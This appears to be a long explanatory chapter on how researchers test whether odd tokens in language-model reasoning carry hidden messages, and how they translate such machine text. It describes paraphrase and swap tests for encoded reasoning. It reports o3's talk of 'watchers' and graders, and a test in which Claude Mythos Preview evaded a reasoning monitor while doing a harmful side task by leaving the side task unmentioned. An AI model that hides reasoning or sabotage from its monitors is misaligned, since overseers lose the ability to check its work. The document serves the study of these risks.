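Comparing finished models from different companies can't separate the possible causes, because the models differ in almost every way. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the length penalty and the pull towards the original model. A version of their experiment for long reasoning would also have to vary which text the model first learns to imitate, and whether any of the reward depends on the reasoning.

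## Telling a message from filler

Editing the odd text in a model's reasoning is a more direct way to find out what the text does than comparing finished models. Researchers can take one attempt at a problem, change only the odd tokens, make the model answer immediately, and measure how often it is still right. If the model could keep reasoning before it answered, it could work out again whatever the edit removed. One edit is rarely enough to tell whether the tokens are a message, filler or a by-product of training.

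### Five edits and what they leave in place

The simplest edit is to delete the odd tokens. If the model answers just as well without them, it didn't need them for that answer, as one would expect if they were a by-product. If accuracy falls, the tokens mattered. But they could have been either a message or filler, because deletion removes both their content and their positions.

Replacing the unreadable tokens with the same number of dots removes their content but keeps their positions. If the model is as accurate with the dots as it was with the original tokens, it mainly needed the extra positions for computation.

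Shuffling keeps the tokens and destroys their order. A calculation should suffer from this, but a code that counts repeated words would survive it.

Researchers can also replace the odd tokens with ones the model wrote for another problem. Suppose the original tokens carried the intermediate result 12 and the replacements carry 35. If the tokens are a message, the model should tend to give the answer that follows from 35. That result would be very good evidence of a message, because general damage to the text would not lead to that particular wrong answer.

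The last edit is to have another model paraphrase the text. A paraphrase keeps what the second model understood and loses the exact spelling, punctuation and choice of synonyms. If the original model's accuracy doesn't drop when it uses the paraphrase, the useful content was readable, at least to the paraphraser. If accuracy drops, the paraphraser may have missed useful content or made mistakes.

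The invented scores below are for a model that solves 80% of 400 problems when its reasoning contains a stretch of odd tokens.

| Edit | What remains of the odd text | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 80% |
| Delete | Nothing | 60% |
| Replace with dots | The number of positions | 76% |
| Shuffle | The tokens, in another order | 77% |
| Swap | Similar text about another problem | 77% |
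| Paraphrase at half the length | What the paraphraser understood | 69% |

Deletion lowers the score by 20 points and dots restore 16 of them, so the token positions account for about 80% of the effect. Swapping in text about the wrong problem works as well as dots, which supports this conclusion. If the tokens had carried intermediate results, dots would have restored little, and the swap might have scored below 60%, because a wrong result can be worse than none.

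The model scores lower with the paraphrase than with the dots. The paraphrase is half as long and gives the model fewer positions to use, so the lower score could come from the length rather than the loss of a hidden code. Padding the paraphrase with dots to the original length would show whether length was the reason.

The remaining four-point gap between dots and the original text could be due to content or to chance. If the two scores came from separate sets of 400 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points. Comparing the answers problem by problem is more sensitive, and Greenblatt does this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*.

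It also matters which tokens an experiment tests together. OpenAI's o3 might use "overshadows" once in an intelligible phrase and later repeat it in a loop. The loop could be a by-product even if the single use has a meaning, and an experiment that deletes every "overshadows" at once couldn't separate the effects of the two uses.

Readable reasoning can fail these tests too. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of open models' reasoning steps had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. Removing half the steps hardly lowered performance. Some of those steps may still have been useful, since checking a calculation changes the answer only if the calculation was wrong.

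### When the edit itself does the damage

The main difficulty with all these tests is that edited text is unfamiliar to the model. A model learns to continue text like that in its training data, which rarely includes an argument with its middle missing or a row of dots halfway through a calculation. So accuracy may fall even if the deleted tokens did nothing.

In Greenblatt's results, Gemini 3 Pro got 53.2% of a set of arithmetic problems right with no written reasoning, but only 31.8% when the numbers from 1 to 100 came between the question and the answer. This change only added text, so a lost message can't explain the 21-point drop. The cause is unclear, because a count to 300 raised the same model's accuracy on competition problems from 46.1% to 53.3%.

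A loss of accuracy after shuffling is also not enough to show that the order of the text carried a message. *Reading Between the Dots* tested DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, with filler made of numbers or letters. On one task, filler in the usual order raised accuracy about ten points more than the same filler in scrambled order, although neither version contained anything about the problem.

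One control is to add the dots without removing anything. If that alone lowered the hypothetical score from 80% to 76%, it would be enough to explain the four-point drop in the dot test. Swapped text is also a useful control because the model wrote it, so it should look fairly familiar to the model.

Another remedy is to train the model on the edited text so that it is no longer unfamiliar, though this takes more compute. Training tests whether a model can learn to do without the odd tokens, which is slightly different from editing a finished model's text to test whether that model relies on them.

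An unchanged score is easier to interpret than a lower one, because unfamiliarity usually lowers scores. If a model does equally well after someone deletes half a page of strange words, there is no drop in score to explain.

### Why empty positions can help

A dot gives the model no information about the problem, but it adds a position where every layer can compute and store something.

The extra computation that dots allow has to happen in parallel. A network with 60 layers can chain at most 60 layer steps before it outputs the next token, however many dots the text contains. Written reasoning also allows more parallel computation, but it can make the chain longer too, because each chosen token goes back through all the layers.

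According to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, the position that produces the answer uses attention to collect what the network computed at the filler positions. Attention only reaches earlier positions, so the network cannot use filler placed before the question to process it. *Reading Between the Dots* supports this, since filler before the question gave no gain on the tasks its researchers tried.

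*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a small network could learn to use dots in this way. In its main task, 3SUM, the network must determine whether any three digit strings in a list sum to a multiple of ten in every digit position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

A list of twelve items contains 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. Attention compares positions in pairs, so it is hard for a small network to check all the triples at once for a sum of zero. With enough dots, the network can add one pair at each dot, and its next layer can check whether a third item brings that sum to zero. At the answer position, the network then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

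Pfau and his co-authors trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on ten million such problems. Half of the examples included the written-out sums of the pairs, and the other half had dots instead. On lists of six items, models learned the task with or without dots. On lists of twelve, the model with dots was right every time, while a model that answered immediately reached 66%, close to guessing, despite training for five times as many steps.

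Models needed the written examples to learn to use the dots. Those trained only on dots got 71% on lists of fourteen items, the same as without any filler. Training on written reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier results failed to teach models to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Models can use dots to sum pairs because each sum is independent of the others, but not to carry out a procedure in which every step depends on the one before.

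In a second task, the model had to count pairs that added up to zero, but the digits were encoded and the key came at the end of the list. The filler was the list repeated with dots in between. The best accuracy was 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with written reasoning and 78.7% with neither. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%.

There is also a theoretical limit to what filler can do. A transformer that answers at once can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of a fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Adding dots doesn't let it solve problems outside this class, unless the number of dots grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A long enough chain of thought can let it solve problems outside TC⁰. Working out the final order of some objects after a long series of rearrangements is thought to be one such problem.

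The number of steps a task needs can also help distinguish a message from filler. If a task needs more dependent steps than the network has layers, and a model solves it only with the help of odd text, filler such as dots would not have been enough, so the content of the text must matter. But it is hard to be sure how many steps a task needs, since the model may have found a shortcut.

### Filler in current models

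Large models at first seemed unable to use filler without special training. Sachan's 2023 post, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, reported mostly null results, as did the other tests of that period. Fixed text can't provide information about a particular task, but it does give the model extra computation. One commenter on the post considered only the information when arguing that meaningless tokens should never help.

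Greenblatt's tests in late 2025 had different results. He used competition problems and generated arithmetic expressions, each with six to eight whole numbers. The prompt showed ten solved examples and told the model to give only the number. Below are some of the arithmetic results, using the count and number of repeats that worked best in earlier trials on Anthropic's models.

| Model | Question once | Question, then 1 to 100 | Question ten times |
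|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% |

Repeating the question is a little different from adding dots, because the copies contain information. In the first copy, the network processes the early words without access to the later ones, but in the second, every word can draw on the whole question. This may be why repetition helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro when counting did not. The oldest model to gain from repetition was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024.

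The kind of filler made little difference to Claude Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems. The model scored 45% without filler, 51% with either counting or the dummy text "lorem ipsum", and 50% with rows of dots.

The prompt also told the model that filler would give it extra space to process the problem, and a reader wondered whether this announcement had made it try harder. Greenblatt tested the two separately, and accuracy was 45.8% with only the announcement and 50.4% with only the filler. So the tokens themselves are responsible, although a strange row of numbers might still act as a cue. The comment under Sachan's post had also suggested that odd input might prompt a model to look harder.

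*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) provides better evidence that filler is more than a cue. Its four tasks require the model to combine facts or calculations, such as adding 93 to Mozart's age at death. Without written reasoning, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on sums with one fact, and from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations. Kimi K2, another open model, improved from 18% to 36% on the equations. These problems require sequential steps, but few enough to fit within the model's layers.

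How much filler helps depends a lot on the task. On sums with two facts, DeepSeek V3 gained only three points, although using a count as filler turned about 9% of its answers from wrong to right. The count must also have turned many right answers wrong, so it affected more answers than the change in accuracy shows. DeepSeek V3 gained little on Greenblatt's arithmetic, and another comment on the Redwood blog reports no significant gain in a separate attempt with the same model. A null result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use filler.

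Models can also write the filler themselves. Kimi K2.5, which was trained to reason in words, was given examples with filler and told not to use words. It wrote filler in 71% of attempts. When it did, its accuracy on the equations was 39% with 25 dots and 46% when it counted to 25, compared with 29% without filler.

Measurements of attention fit the idea that the dots relay information. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position normally gives up to 15.8% of its attention to the question. With dots in between, this falls to 3% or 4%, while ten dots together receive 13% and a hundred receive 18%. The dots in turn attend to the question.

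In each of 500 pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts, the researchers copied the values stored at the positions of 100 dots from one problem (the donor) into the other. They copied the values rather than the dots because all dots are the same, so swapping them would do nothing. When the model's possible next tokens were ranked by probability, the copying moved the donor's answer from 96th place to 11th.

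The model switched completely to the donor's answer in 13% of the pairs. On the equations, the same operation changed 35% of the answers but produced the donor's answer in only 6% of cases, which means much of its effect was disruption. Still, a general cue to try harder could not favour one specific answer.

The stored values at the dots clearly matter, but the dots are not a message, because copying them into another model's prompt would pass on nothing about Mozart. Swapping the tokens in any odd text tests whether they carry a message. To test whether the model computes something at those positions, one can swap the stored values instead. If the text is filler, only swapping the stored values should change the model's output.

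### Gibberish that earns a reward

Odd text that passes none of these tests may have spread during training because it happened to accompany correct answers. The way a developer calculates credit affects how easily this can happen. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe the training of a small reasoning model at the AI company Zyphra. For most of the reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each problem, and Zyphra divided the usual credit by the average reward:

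(r − m) / m

where r is the attempt's reward, 1 or 0, and m is the average reward of the 16 attempts. There was also an adjustment for length when at least two attempts succeeded.

If half of the attempts succeed, each success gets a credit of 1. If only one of the 16 succeeds, m is 1/16, so the success gets a credit of 15 and each failure gets −1. A rare token that the model happened to pick in the successful attempt would get the same credit of 15 as the step that solved the problem.

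Such luck should balance out over many attempts, as with other useless habits, but a rare token appears in very few of them. A single credit of 15 makes the token more likely in later attempts, so it has more chances to appear in another success.

Washbourne and colleagues watched for such problems by tracking the share of tokens with ID numbers in the top tenth of the tokeniser's range, about 26,000 tokens that tend to be unusual. A rise in this share often came before other signs of trouble. They also compressed each attempt in chunks. If any chunk shrank to less than 5% of its original size, which indicates heavy repetition, they set the attempt's reward to zero even if the final answer was correct.

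This rule considers only the form of the text, so a long row of dots that let the model do more computation would also lose its reward. So would the repetitive messages that the LSTM agents used to name items for each other, if a chunk of them was uniform enough, even though those messages formed a working code.

Meta reported a late increase in CWM's gibberish, especially on tasks where the model worked as an agent on software. This is consistent with the gibberish being a by-product, but also with it helping some attempts succeed. Deleting it from the successful attempts and testing the answers again could distinguish between these explanations.

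### Models that learn from wrong reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University ran the experiment in which incorrect or irrelevant reasoning did not hurt a model's performance on a formal task. The lab changed the reasoning that the model learned from, which goes further than editing a finished model's text. According to Quanta Magazine, the lab also found that a model trained only on correct reasoning sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution.

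For that task, a model can learn to give good answers without valid steps before them. The result with irrelevant text is more informative than the result with wrong steps, because wrong steps may still depend on the problem in some regular way that a model could learn to use, just as the translation networks learned to use "punk" for "child". Irrelevant steps lack that connection to the problem but still give the model token positions to compute in, so the result is consistent with the steps acting as filler.

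An experiment that trains a model on irrelevant text is weaker evidence about models that learned from valid reasoning. Such training pushes the model to find some other way to the answer, while a model trained on valid steps may come to depend on them. Swapping a trained model's reasoning between problems would better test whether the model depends on it.

Kambhampati compares the text to mumbling to jog one's memory. On this view, the text makes it easier for the model to retrieve something useful from what it learned in training, and the exact words barely matter, though related ones may help. The text would then fall somewhere between a message and filler. If this is right, replacing it with text from a similar problem should work better than replacing it with text from an unrelated one, and both should work better than having no text.

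Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI is scornful of the critical papers from 2025, but his specific criticism concerns Apple's results rather than Kambhampati's experiment. He attributes Apple's results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. A more relevant objection to Kambhampati's experiment is that findings about small, open models may not hold for the most capable ones. All the researchers Quanta interviewed accepted this.

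Bubeck also says that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would, and that anyone can look at the reasoning behind its 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. But OpenAI released only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders cannot delete, shuffle or swap parts of the original reasoning.

### Looking for hidden content in readable text

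A model could also hide a message in text that looks normal. It might use a bulleted list for one result and a numbered list for another, then rely on the difference later. Anthropic tested for this in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, whose reasoning appeared to be in consistently ordinary language. The test followed a procedure that the researcher Fabien Roger had published in 2025:

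1. Collect 9,000 maths transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning, all with written reasoning and no use of tools.
2. Make a second version in which another model, Claude Sonnet 4, has paraphrased the reasoning.
3. Take two copies of the base model, from before the reinforcement learning, and briefly train one on each version.
4. Compare the two on an internal set of maths problems, with 16 attempts at each.

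The two models scored very similarly. Anthropic concludes that anything lost in paraphrasing did not meaningfully improve performance, and that people could probably understand most of the information the model uses in its maths reasoning.

Each copy was trained on the kind of reasoning it then had to write, so unfamiliar text is less of a problem in this test than in a simple edit. But the test relies on an extra assumption, that brief training is enough to pass on a hidden code. If it was not, both copies would have scored alike even if Mythos Preview used a code, because neither would have learned it. The test would also miss a signal that survives paraphrasing, such as the order in which the model tries things.

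The test covered only maths, and the transcripts came from an earlier version of the model. That version had already been through most of the reinforcement learning, though, and Anthropic expects such a code to develop gradually.

The method would be harder to apply to text like the later Mythos 5's card puzzle, because Sonnet 4 would first have to work out what "seat" and "drains" mean. If it failed and the scores fell, the drop would show that the notation had useful content, but not that anyone had hidden it.

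Reasoning without a hidden code can still leave out important things. In another test in the same system card, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to carry out a harmful side task while avoiding suspicion from a monitor that could read its reasoning. It succeeded in about 4% to 5% of attempts, more than earlier models. When it had plenty of room to reason, it did better than those models because it wrote about the main task and didn't mention the side task.

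## Translating unreadable output from how it is used

Swapping odd tokens between problems can show that they carry a message, but not what the message is. Some machine prose is easy to translate because people can read both versions. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example from a program that turns the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge", and any programmer can check the result. With an invented code, nobody knows both languages, and there are no parallel texts to learn from. Researchers can still observe when a model produces an expression and what happens next.

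### Matching beliefs

In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Andreas, Dragan and Klein translated the messages of agents that had learned to play games together. Each message was a list of 64 numbers rather than a string of words, but the method doesn't depend on this format. They could not simply pair a machine message with what a person said in the same situation, because the two might serve different purposes. For example, when two cars approach a crossing, one driver might report its position at every step, while another might only announce that it is entering.

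They instead looked for the phrase that would leave a listener with nearly the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Call that situation *a*, and what the listener can see *b*. A listener who knows how often the speaker sends a message *z* in each situation can work backwards using Bayes' rule:

β(z, b) = p(a | z, b) = p(z | a) · p(a, b) / Σ p(z | a′) · p(a′, b)

The sum runs over all the situations a′ that the speaker might be in, so β is a probability distribution over them. The mismatch between a message z and a phrase z′ is the KL divergence between the beliefs they produce, averaged over the situations in which speakers might use both:

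q(z, z′) = E[ KL( β(z, b) ‖ β(z′, b) ) ]

The best translation is the phrase with the lowest q.

Suppose an agent wants one, two or three balls, each equally often, and sometimes sends the invented word "zub". People in the same position sometimes say "some balls" or "lots of balls". The first three columns of numbers show how often speakers use each expression, and the last three show what a listener with no other information should believe after receiving it.

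| Speaker wants | Use of "zub" | Use of "some balls" | Use of "lots of balls" | Belief after "zub" | Belief after "some balls" | Belief after "lots of balls" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ball | 10% | 30% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Two balls | 10% | 40% | 15% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Three balls | 80% | 30% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| KL divergence from "zub" | | | | 0 | 0.54 nats | 0.12 nats |

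"Lots of balls" is a better translation of "zub" than "some balls". People say "some balls" whatever number they want, so it tells the listener little. A method that picks whatever people most often say in the same situations would choose "some balls", because people would say it 31% of the time when the agent sends "zub", compared with 26% for "lots of balls".

Andreas and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified game with one message and a reward between 0 and 1. If the divergence is at most D, a listener who acts sensibly on the translation earns at most √(2D) less reward on average than one who knows the original language. The guarantee is loose, since a divergence of 0.12 allows a loss of 0.49, and guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires a divergence below 0.005.

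Preserving beliefs and preserving actions can require different translations. In one example from Andreas and colleagues, a speaker has to tell a listener whether a shape is large or small. The speaker's language has a name for each of three shapes, but the listener's has only "many" and "few", for the number of sides. "Many" covers the large hexagon and a small shape, while "few" covers only a large shape. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the more accurate belief, but only "few" guarantees the right action, even though it misleads the listener about the shape. Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them.

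They tested the method on three games. In two of them, the speaker had to identify one of two colours or one of two bird photographs. In the third, two drivers who could not see each other had to reach their destinations without colliding. To provide the human examples, workers on Mechanical Turk played 382 driving games using messages of one to three words. To make the tests repeatable, the team built a simple model of a human listener, which agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other two games.

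In the main test, this simulated listener received a translated message and had to pick the speaker's situation from two options, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the scores from *Translating Neuralese*.

| Game | Agents with each other | Human messages, untranslated | Random translation | Likeliest human phrase | Belief matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 100% | 83% | 50% | 72% | 86% |
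| Birds | 95% | 77% | 50% | 57% | 75% |
| Driving | 85% | 77% | 50% | 45% | 57% |

In the colour task, the simulated listener did slightly better with translated machine messages than with real human ones, probably because the agents had found a more effective way to describe colours. In the driving task, belief matching was only a little better than guessing.

The team also replayed recorded human games to an agent, with the person's messages translated into the agent's code. The cars completed the task 67% of the time with belief matching and 64% of the time with random translations. As with Facebook's negotiation bots, success at the task is therefore weak evidence unless a wrong translation does much worse.

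Belief matching requires an estimate of how often the speaker sends each message in each situation. In a game, researchers can put the agent in any situation and observe what it sends. Most written reasoning has no defined set of situations to test, although the card puzzle that Claude Mythos 5 worked on comes close, since the deal fixes the position of every card. The method can also only translate a message into a phrase from an existing list, which in the bird experiment contained only the 50 most frequent pairs of words. If no phrase on the list fits, the method still returns the nearest one.

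A follow-up, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), builds on this approach to look for compositional structure in learned codes. It compares messages with human expressions by what each is true of, both in the original game and in other possible games. This guards against matching a message to an expression when the two happen to agree only in the original game.

### Translating without paired examples

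Belief matching still requires knowing the situation behind each message. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) attempts translation without this information. Its system learned from a collection of agents' messages and a collection of English captions, with no record of which captions went with which messages.

The sender saw a photograph and sent six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and the receiver had to pick the photograph out of ten. The translation system learned in three steps:

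1. Train a language model on a large body of English.
2. Continue training it on the agents' messages, so that both languages share one set of internal vectors.
3. Train it to repair damaged text in each language, and to recover a text after translating it into the other language and back.

This can work only if the two languages have similar patterns. For example, giraffes often appear near trees, so if the words "giraffe" and "tree" tend to occur together in captions, the symbols for them should too.

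The team compared games in which the other nine photographs were more or less similar to the target. In the table, entropy measures how unpredictable the messages were, and BLEU, scored out of 100, compares each translation with the closest of five human captions. CLIP, a model trained on images and text, scored how well each translation fitted the photograph.

| The other nine photographs | Receiver's accuracy | Message entropy | BLEU | CLIP score |
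|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same category (other giraffes) | 71% | 6.8 | 7.4 | 0.180 |
| Same broad group (other animals) | 77% | 9.3 | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| Any photographs | 80% | 7.8 | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| Nine different categories | 78% | 7.7 | 9.2 | 0.191 |
| Control: untrained agents | 14% | 14.3 | 0.07 | 0.151 |

Low BLEU scores don't show that the messages had little content, because the same system scored only 5.65 on Chinese captions, although it had fewer of those to learn from. The CLIP scores measure more clearly how much was missing. Human captions score about 0.29, so even the best translations closed less than a third of the gap between the control and a human caption.

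The control is also weaker than it looks. Translations of the untrained agents' messages had almost nothing in common with any caption, so they were poor English as well as poor translations. Fluent captions of the wrong photographs would be a fairer comparison, because any sentence about a man on a street shares some words with many captions.

The translation system sometimes invented details. One translation correctly described several things in the photograph and then added "and a mouse", though the photograph showed no mouse. Levy and colleagues suggest that the system had learned how long captions usually are and kept writing until it reached that length.

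The codes translated worst when the other photographs showed things related to the target, such as a cow when the target was a giraffe. Agents in these games used the most varied and unpredictable messages. When all the photographs came from a single category, the codes were simpler and easier to translate, but the agents made the most mistakes. The team suspects that these agents relied on features such as camera angle, background and object size.

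Codes in which each symbol stands for one attribute tended to score lower, though they might seem the easiest to translate. Codes did better when whole messages corresponded to familiar concepts. These correlations are tentative because the team translated only three codes for each type of game.

Each code probably needs its own translation system. When the team trained agents again from a different random start, the messages that translated well were for different photographs, which suggests the new agents had a different code.

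Sullivan and Koller report something similar for written reasoning. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on GSM8K, each five times with rewards for correct answers and five times by imitating written solutions. They then gave the opening part of one model's reasoning, without the question, to the other four models trained in the same way and had them guess the first model's final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the models trained with rewards were worse at guessing from each other's reasoning than the models trained by imitation. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, the opposite was true.

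Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifts in its own direction, so even a model trained on the same problems may not be able to follow another's reasoning. But models that imitate the same solutions should be able to follow each other's reasoning easily, which makes them a demanding comparison. Separate chat models also had more trouble following the rewarded Llama and Gemma models, so their reasoning may simply have been less clear. A more direct test would be to check whether each model understands its own reasoning better than the other four do, as it should if each run drifts in its own direction.

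### Collecting every use of a word

A familiar word with a new meaning needs a different method, because readers may not notice that it needs translating. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a Llama model trained on reward writes about the cost of a dog while calculating the cost of grooming. A reader can notice the new meaning because the problem gives no price for the dog.

Dictionary editors collect examples of a word, sort them by what the word refers to, and compare one period with another. In work for OpenAI and Apollo Research, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) did much the same in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, but compared successive training versions of o3 instead of historical periods.

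Schoen and Nitishinskaya first had to find words worth looking up. Comparing word frequencies with those in ordinary web text picks out only extreme cases, so they had to find "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" by reading transcripts. The post on OpenAI's blog does not report how many hours, readers or transcripts this took, so it is hard to estimate how much reading would be needed to do the same for another model.

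The researchers then took the uses of these three words, and of "reward", from five test scenarios. They recorded whether each use referred to something inside the scenario's story or something outside it, such as a system that grades the model. They then compared the totals across versions of the model.

This kind of sorting identifies roughly what a word refers to but does not define it. An "aggregator" outside the story could be a program that combines several scores, a person who reads them, or the whole grading process. Sorting unclear cases also takes judgement, and someone who expects a word's meaning to change may assign the new meaning to doubtful late uses and the old meaning to doubtful early ones. Hiding the model version from the people sorting the examples would prevent this, and having two people sort them separately would show how often the judgement is unclear.

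### Asking the model for a definition

Asking a model what it means by "marinade" could save a lot of reading, but the model can give a plausible definition whether or not that is how it uses the word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested such definitions in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, using words they had taught the model, so they knew each word's purpose.

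They added a new token to Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, and trained only that token's vector, keeping all the existing weights fixed. Each training example had an ordinary question, the request "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, and an answer with some property, such as being a single sentence. The model never saw a description of the property.

The team then asked the model twelve questions about what the word meant, requesting synonyms, descriptions or instructions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined the replies into one definition. The team replaced the new word with this definition and checked whether the model's answers changed in the same way, a test they call plug-in evaluation. In the results table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

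| Property of the answers | New word | Definition | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% ("identical") |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusal to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |

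The definitions worked nearly as well as the new words on average (83% compared with 92%), but a definition can score high without being right. The word for wrong answers came from examples of incorrect or badly flawed answers. Its definition was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and often to give one random word or a random string of characters. Such answers are wrong, which would explain the score of 127%, but they are wrong in a different way from the examples. The test measured only how wrong the answers were, so it could not detect the difference.

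Some definitions may also have come from the model showing the behaviour rather than describing it. When asked about the word that made it overuse "like", the model tended to overuse "like" in its answers, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up on this.

The synonyms seem to reflect where the tokens started more than what they learned. For the token that produced short answers, the synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate", and its vector had started as a copy of the vector for "accurate". For the token that produced frequent use of "like", they included "solitary", "lone" and "single", and its vector had started as a copy of the vector for "single". Asking for an "accurate" answer also shortened the model's answers by 27% of the full amount, so a synonym can have some effect without reflecting what the token learned.

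In the best-known example, from an informal test, the team asked the model for synonyms of the one-sentence word. Its reply included "lack" and a false etymology, which traced the word to Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Asking for "a lack answer" still reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The resulting recipe for tiramisu included the line "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

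Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect a model similarly but seem unrelated to each other to human readers. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Google made both models, so this is limited evidence about other companies' models. The choice of word mattered, since asking for a "record" answer barely changed the number of sentences. But people might also guess that a "lack answer" should leave something out, so a test with human readers would show whether the synonym is machine-only.

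Words such as o3's "watchers" are harder to define in this way because they acquired their new uses while training changed the whole model, and because the model can still answer with the ordinary English meaning. Plug-in evaluation could still help. Researchers could replace "watchers" in a piece of reasoning with a proposed definition, let the model continue, and compare the result with what it does after the original word.

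### Checking a translation

A translation should predict what the model does in cases that weren't used to produce the translation. Researchers can build a dictionary from half the transcripts and test it on the other half. If "seat" in the card puzzle means a place where a card can go, then a legal place should exist whenever the model writes that a card has a seat.

Sullivan and Koller's guessing test could serve as a more general check. A reader would get a translation of the first part of the reasoning and guess the answer the model later gave. Comparing the reader's score with the score for the untranslated text is important because models could read BabelTele without translation.

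This check is weaker if the translator is good at the task, because it might solve the problem itself and include the solution in its translation without understanding any of the original. The most useful cases are therefore those where the model gave a wrong answer. A translation that preserves the reasoning should lead the reader to the same mistake, while a translator that solved the problem itself would lead the reader to the right answer.

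Levy and colleagues propose another check: translate an agent's message into English and back into the code, then give the result to the original receiver to test how much of the message survived. If the English version left out the giraffe, the receiver should choose less accurately from the new message.

But a consistent mistake can go unnoticed when a message is translated into English and back. If the system always translates the code for "giraffe" as "zebra", and "zebra" back into the code for "giraffe", the receiver will get exactly the original message. Levy and colleagues' system trains on this kind of back-and-forth translation, so it could learn such a swap. Comparing the English with the photograph would reveal the mistake.

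The translation should also work better than a fluent text with the same style and length but the wrong content, such as the translation of a different message. Suppose the receiver finds the right photograph 78% of the time with the original messages and 60% of the time after they are translated and then translated back. If translations of messages about similar photographs gave 55%, the correct translations would have preserved little beyond the general subject, but if they gave 10%, no better than guessing, the correct translations would have preserved much more. For the definitions in Hewitt and colleagues' study, a useful comparison would be another way of giving bad answers, such as confident factual errors instead of random characters.

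### Why several translations can fit

More than one translation may pass all these checks, because two different meanings can fit every use of a word. The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated this in *Word and Object* (1960) with an imagined linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "rabbit parts" or "a stage in a rabbit's life", since all of these are present whenever a rabbit is.

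The same problem affects "scoreboard" if the model uses the word only where one system both monitors and scores the model. "Monitor" and "grader" then fit every example equally well, and belief matching would not distinguish between them. Researchers could separate the two meanings by checking whether the model uses the word in a scenario with a monitor but no score, and in another with a score but no monitor. Schoen and Nitishinskaya already used pairs of scenarios that differ in one detail, such as whether a high or a low test score would block the model's deployment.

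The model may also not make the distinction the translator is looking for. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, o3 uses "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably. In one passage it calls the same process both an evaluation and a training environment. Translating its words as either "test" or "training" would add a distinction the original may not contain.

Other words have too little context to settle their meaning. In one transcript, o3 considers whether anyone might notice that it is running code and writes, "They can inspect vantage of conversation". "Record" or "contents" would fit in place of "vantage", but so would leaving the word out. In another, it writes "But bigger vantage" before considering how a test might work, which can naturally be read as "bigger picture". "View" roughly fits both uses, but two uses are not enough to show that "vantage" has one meaning, or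 that it contributes anything.

Some meanings may have no short English translation. Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no everyday term for this property, but 67% of Gemma's answers had it when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

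Longer passages can be ambiguous even when the meaning of each word is fairly clear. In the LessWrong discussion *metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, a co-author of the post writes that o3's reasoning is often compatible with "many mutually exclusive stories" about why it acted as it did. The reasoning jumps between possibilities, and the co-author likens summarizing it as one coherent account to reading tea leaves. The researchers therefore published several transcripts in full.

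## Translating unreadable output from the model's internal activity

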